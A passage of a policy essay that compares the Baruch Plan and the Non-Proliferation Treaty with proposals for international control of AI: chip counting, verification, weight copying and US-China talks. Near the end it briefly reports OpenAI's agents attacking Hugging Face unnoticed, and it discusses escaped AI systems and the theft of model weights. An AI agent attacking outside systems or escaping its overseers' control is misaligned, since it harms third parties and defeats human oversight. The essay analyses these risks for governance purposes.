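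1. A UN Atomic Development Authority would own every mine for uranium and similar materials, and every plant that refined them.
2. It alone would do dangerous work, including research on weapons, so its scientists would know as much as anyone who tried to cheat.
3. Countries could run power stations under licence, using material that the Authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it.
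4. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. If the agreement collapsed and every government seized the plants on its own soil, none would have a large head start.
5. The United States would hand over its information, its plants and finally its bombs, in stages.

Ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what the uranium was for. The third step relied on a kind of denaturing that is technically impossible, though people believed in it at the time. Zaidi and Dafoe think the consultants were sincere and expected the plan to work.

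### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the UN commission, largely because Congress liked him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had met "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005) and presented his own plan. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later.

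| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The Authority owns them | Private industry runs them | No international ownership |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | In the last stage | In the last stage | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| What happens to cheats | Other countries get early warning | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly by atomic attack | Each country punishes its own offenders |
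| Security Council veto | Not a central issue | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States revealed anything. If the talks had then broken down, the Americans would have kept their bombs and gained a map of Soviet uranium. The sequence Gromyko proposed was just as lopsided, since the United States would have disarmed almost at once.

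Baruch argued hardest about the veto, although Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that it hardly mattered. If a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war without asking the Security Council. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood the abstentions as a veto, because the plan was pointless without the Soviet Union. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) recounts that the UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957.

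### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the failure. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials were in no hurry to reach an agreement because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Groves believed the Soviet Union had only poor uranium and would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to exploit it quickly. One American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

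Clearer policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, because the two countries faced a trade-off between transparency and security. The United States needed inspectors to see enough of the Soviet Union to rule out a secret bomb project. But the more the inspectors saw, the better American bombers would know where to strike. An agreement was possible only if

access needed to catch cheating < access that makes a country unsafe

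In 1946 no level of access satisfied both sides. Stalin had some reason to worry, since several American generals favoured a preventive war while only the United States had the bomb. Even Bertrand Russell, according to a member of his audience, argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had one too.

Later agreements avoided the trade-off by limiting things that countries could count from outside. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers each had. Each used satellites to count the other's silos, so neither had to admit inspectors.

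Zaidi and Dafoe also draw a more hopeful lesson, that a crisis can make people willing to discuss radical proposals. In the 1940s governments discussed international ownership of the entire industry behind the bomb, a scheme proposed for no other weapon. The bomb was spectacular, the war had just convinced many people that ordinary politics had failed, and the scientists used their new fame to campaign. But by the middle of 1946 both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The United States had made the idea official policy only in a form that let it back out early without losing much. The crisis got the proposal a hearing for less than a year, but did not make either government willing to accept the risks.

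### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty did better

In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, thought eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how this prospect drew the United States and the Soviet Union into a "tacit partnership". Serious negotiations began in 1965 and produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament.

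Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, China, India and Israel have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built a few and dismantled them, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. The treaty is not the only reason these five countries have none, since American protection also gave Germany and Japan less need for a bomb.

Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues compared the treaty with the Baruch Plan in a 2025 study for RAND, an American research institute. According to Hatz, they concluded that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else. Boudreaux and his colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" would mean and why restraint would benefit them all.

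The explanation is convincing, but the treaty's task was also easier. Baruch was asking Stalin to abandon a bomb he badly wanted, whereas the treaty did not require either superpower to give up any weapons. Most of the sacrifices fell on countries that had none.

A treaty of this type for AI might let the United States and China keep building the most capable systems while stopping others from getting them. It would help against misuse by terrorists but do much less about loss of control, because the systems most likely to escape control would probably belong to those two countries. To reduce that danger, they would have to restrain themselves, which is closer to what Baruch asked for than to what the nuclear treaty achieved.

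### What an inspector can count

The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". Each is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | How soon the IAEA aims to notice a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
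| Low-enriched uranium, as in most reactor fuel | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Inspectors check a plant's books much as an accountant checks a warehouse:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The method has limits even for plutonium. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and can measure it only to within 1 per cent. Eighty kilograms, or ten significant quantities, could then go missing without clearly showing up in the records. The IAEA therefore also relies on cameras, seals and surprise inspections.

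The nearest equivalent of a uranium plant is a data centre full of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 first among those operating in September, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including cooling, that is enough for about 470,000 chips. Nobody could hide a site like this from a satellite or the local power company.

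Smaller sites are harder to find. If the world had 10 million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them, 100,000 would still be missing. A government could spread these across a hundred buildings that each used 2 megawatts, though training one model on so many sites would be slower and harder.

The number that matters would also keep changing. Physics fixes a critical mass, so 8 kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1946. Training an AI model, by contrast, becomes about three times as efficient each year, on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. If that continued, and applied equally to small training runs, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need far fewer within a few years:

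| Years from now | Chips needed for an equally capable model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 |
| 4 | 1,200 |

An agreement with a fixed limit on chips would allow more capable models every year. To hold capability steady, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

### Copying a trained model

A trained model's weights are far harder to count than chips. A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers it has learned, takes up about two terabytes if each is stored in two bytes:

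10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes

The weights of a large AI model can fit on a portable drive. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in under half an hour, whereas the United States had to build an enormous factory to make its first few kilograms of plutonium.

The accounting formula cannot detect the theft of model weights. If somebody steals plutonium, the plant has less of it, but a company whose weights have been copied still has all of them. The company might still notice an unusual transfer on its network. Inspectors also can never be sure that a country has deleted its last copy of the weights.

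A thief still needs chips to run the model. Nvidia's H200, a chip sold mainly for AI work, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding a two-terabyte model takes at least 15 of them. If the thief stored the model's numbers less precisely, in half a byte each, four would be enough. Limits on chips therefore couldn't stop a small group from using a stolen model, but they could stop it from running hundreds of thousands of copies at once. That would matter a great deal if the danger came from large numbers of AIs working as researchers or hackers.

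### The case for controlling chips

Girish Sastry and colleagues set out the main argument for chip controls in a 2024 paper that Hatz cites. They gave four reasons to focus on computing power:

- Large concentrations of chips are easy to detect.
- A supplier can refuse to sell chips to somebody, whereas published ideas are open to everyone.
- Regulators can count chips and estimate how much computing they do.
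- Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

The last reason is the strongest. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Governments that could inspect those companies' sales would know where most new chips went.

An inspector who finds a permitted data centre still has to learn what the chips are doing. Training a more powerful model and answering customers' questions look much the same from outside. Researchers have proposed that chips occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the weights they hold. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training, and they would repeat small parts of it to check that the fingerprints matched. A fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the model. If the method worked, it would ease the trade-off that defeated the Baruch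 Plan, because inspectors could catch cheating without learning much of use to a rival.

In 2023, Mauricio Baker studied how countries had verified three kinds of nuclear agreement to assess whether they could do the same for AI that depends on thousands of specialised chips. He concluded that the problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed, provided governments prepared. They would need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. He also advised them to set up a partial inspection system early, so that they could extend it quickly once they wanted an agreement. The events of 1946 support this advice, since the chance for international control was lost within a year. But Baker's conclusion covers only AI that needs a great many chips, so it is less reassuring if efficiency keeps improving and AI can run on fewer.

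Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes a bargain modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Member countries would regulate their own leading developers, share the benefits of AI, and jointly keep chips from countries that refused to join. Hatz notes the objection that such a club would widen the gap between countries with the technology and those without it, as critics say the nuclear treaty did.

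### The case against the nuclear model

Horowitz and Kahn reject the whole approach in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe the nuclear control system, centered on the IAEA, as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has nothing like this.

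Smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the need for chips. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can delay the spread of a technology, but say that this is different from stopping it. If freely available models become good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, control of the best chips will matter even less.

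Horowitz and Kahn add that military advantage from AI grows gradually. Even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while a somewhat better AI model adds only a little to its advantage. Governments therefore have no obvious threshold to enforce. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might change this by giving its first owner a lasting lead, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

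Ian Stewart, an expert on non-proliferation, made a related case against the IAEA as a model. Hatz reports his objections that software is hard to detect and that private organisations do much of the work. In 1946 a government could have handed over its whole atomic industry because it owned it. The American government doesn't own OpenAI or Anthropic, and would have to buy or seize their data centres before giving them to an international body. AI chips also have millions of peaceful users, who would object to inspections in a way that no civilian user of plutonium could in 1946.

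Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set technical standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. This seems right for most uses of AI, but it would do less about a dangerous system that a company had not yet released, because product standards usually apply only to released products. Their strongest point is that chips will not stay scarce, and it has a nuclear parallel. After the war, the United States secretly tried to buy up the world's best uranium. Groves was confident that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb without it, but the Soviets did so within four years.

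Even so, a few years can be valuable. Horowitz and Kahn argue against controls that would lock a technology away permanently, which is more than most supporters of chip controls need. If the aim is to slow development of the most capable systems while researchers learn to control them, temporary scarcity could be enough. That depends on how long the research takes, which nobody knows.

### MIRI's draft agreement

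In November 2025 MIRI published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how much computing anyone could use to train a model. The limit would be 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Members would register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022 and let inspectors monitor it.

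These two limits support each other. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them working perfectly would take

10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds

or about two years, to reach the ceiling. Real training would take longer. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore not easily break the rule.

Better algorithms would weaken both limits, as they would any fixed limit on chips. MIRI's draft would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the most radical part of the draft and the hardest to enforce, because a researcher can improve an algorithm with a whiteboard and a few chips. In 1946 Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants wanted the Authority to do dangerous research itself, partly so that it would recognise cheating. A coalition that stopped the research altogether might gradually lose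 the ability to recognise cheating.

MIRI thought its draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that they lacked the political will. The draft is useful mainly for giving diplomats a specific starting point if a crisis makes them interested.

### The talks between the United States and China

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next round was set for November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by that month (Berkowitz, *U.S. and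 China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said before a November summit in Shenzhen that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and keep human judgement in control. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also wanted the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models. That could be difficult. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing more complex safety technology required a great deal of trust because each side risked revealing sensitive information. A rival could likewise learn what an AI model can do from its test results.

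At Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described this as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held the separate November round.

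TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check that the other was keeping the military promise. The promise may hold anyway, because neither president is likely to want a machine to start a war. A limit on training would be different, because each government would be giving up something it wanted and would need evidence that the other was doing the same.

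The incident channel is the more practical step because it requires no inspectors and both countries have a reason to use it, since an escaped AI system could spread from one country's networks to the other's within hours. But the channel only helps if someone notices the escape, and in July OpenAI did not know that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face.

Meanwhile the United States is limiting China's access to chips to stay ahead. On 16 November, days before Trump returned from the summit, his Commerce Department tightened the limits on advanced chips for China, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chinese officials could easily see a proposal for joint limits on computing as another Baruch Plan, in which the leading country asks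 its rival to reveal its resources and stay behind.

The export limits could also make a later agreement harder to verify. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s, the best chips it is allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own. He said it was probably many years behind. If China succeeded, inspectors would no longer be able to trace most of the world's advanced chips through the records of a few companies in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. They would need China's permission to count chips inside its factories.
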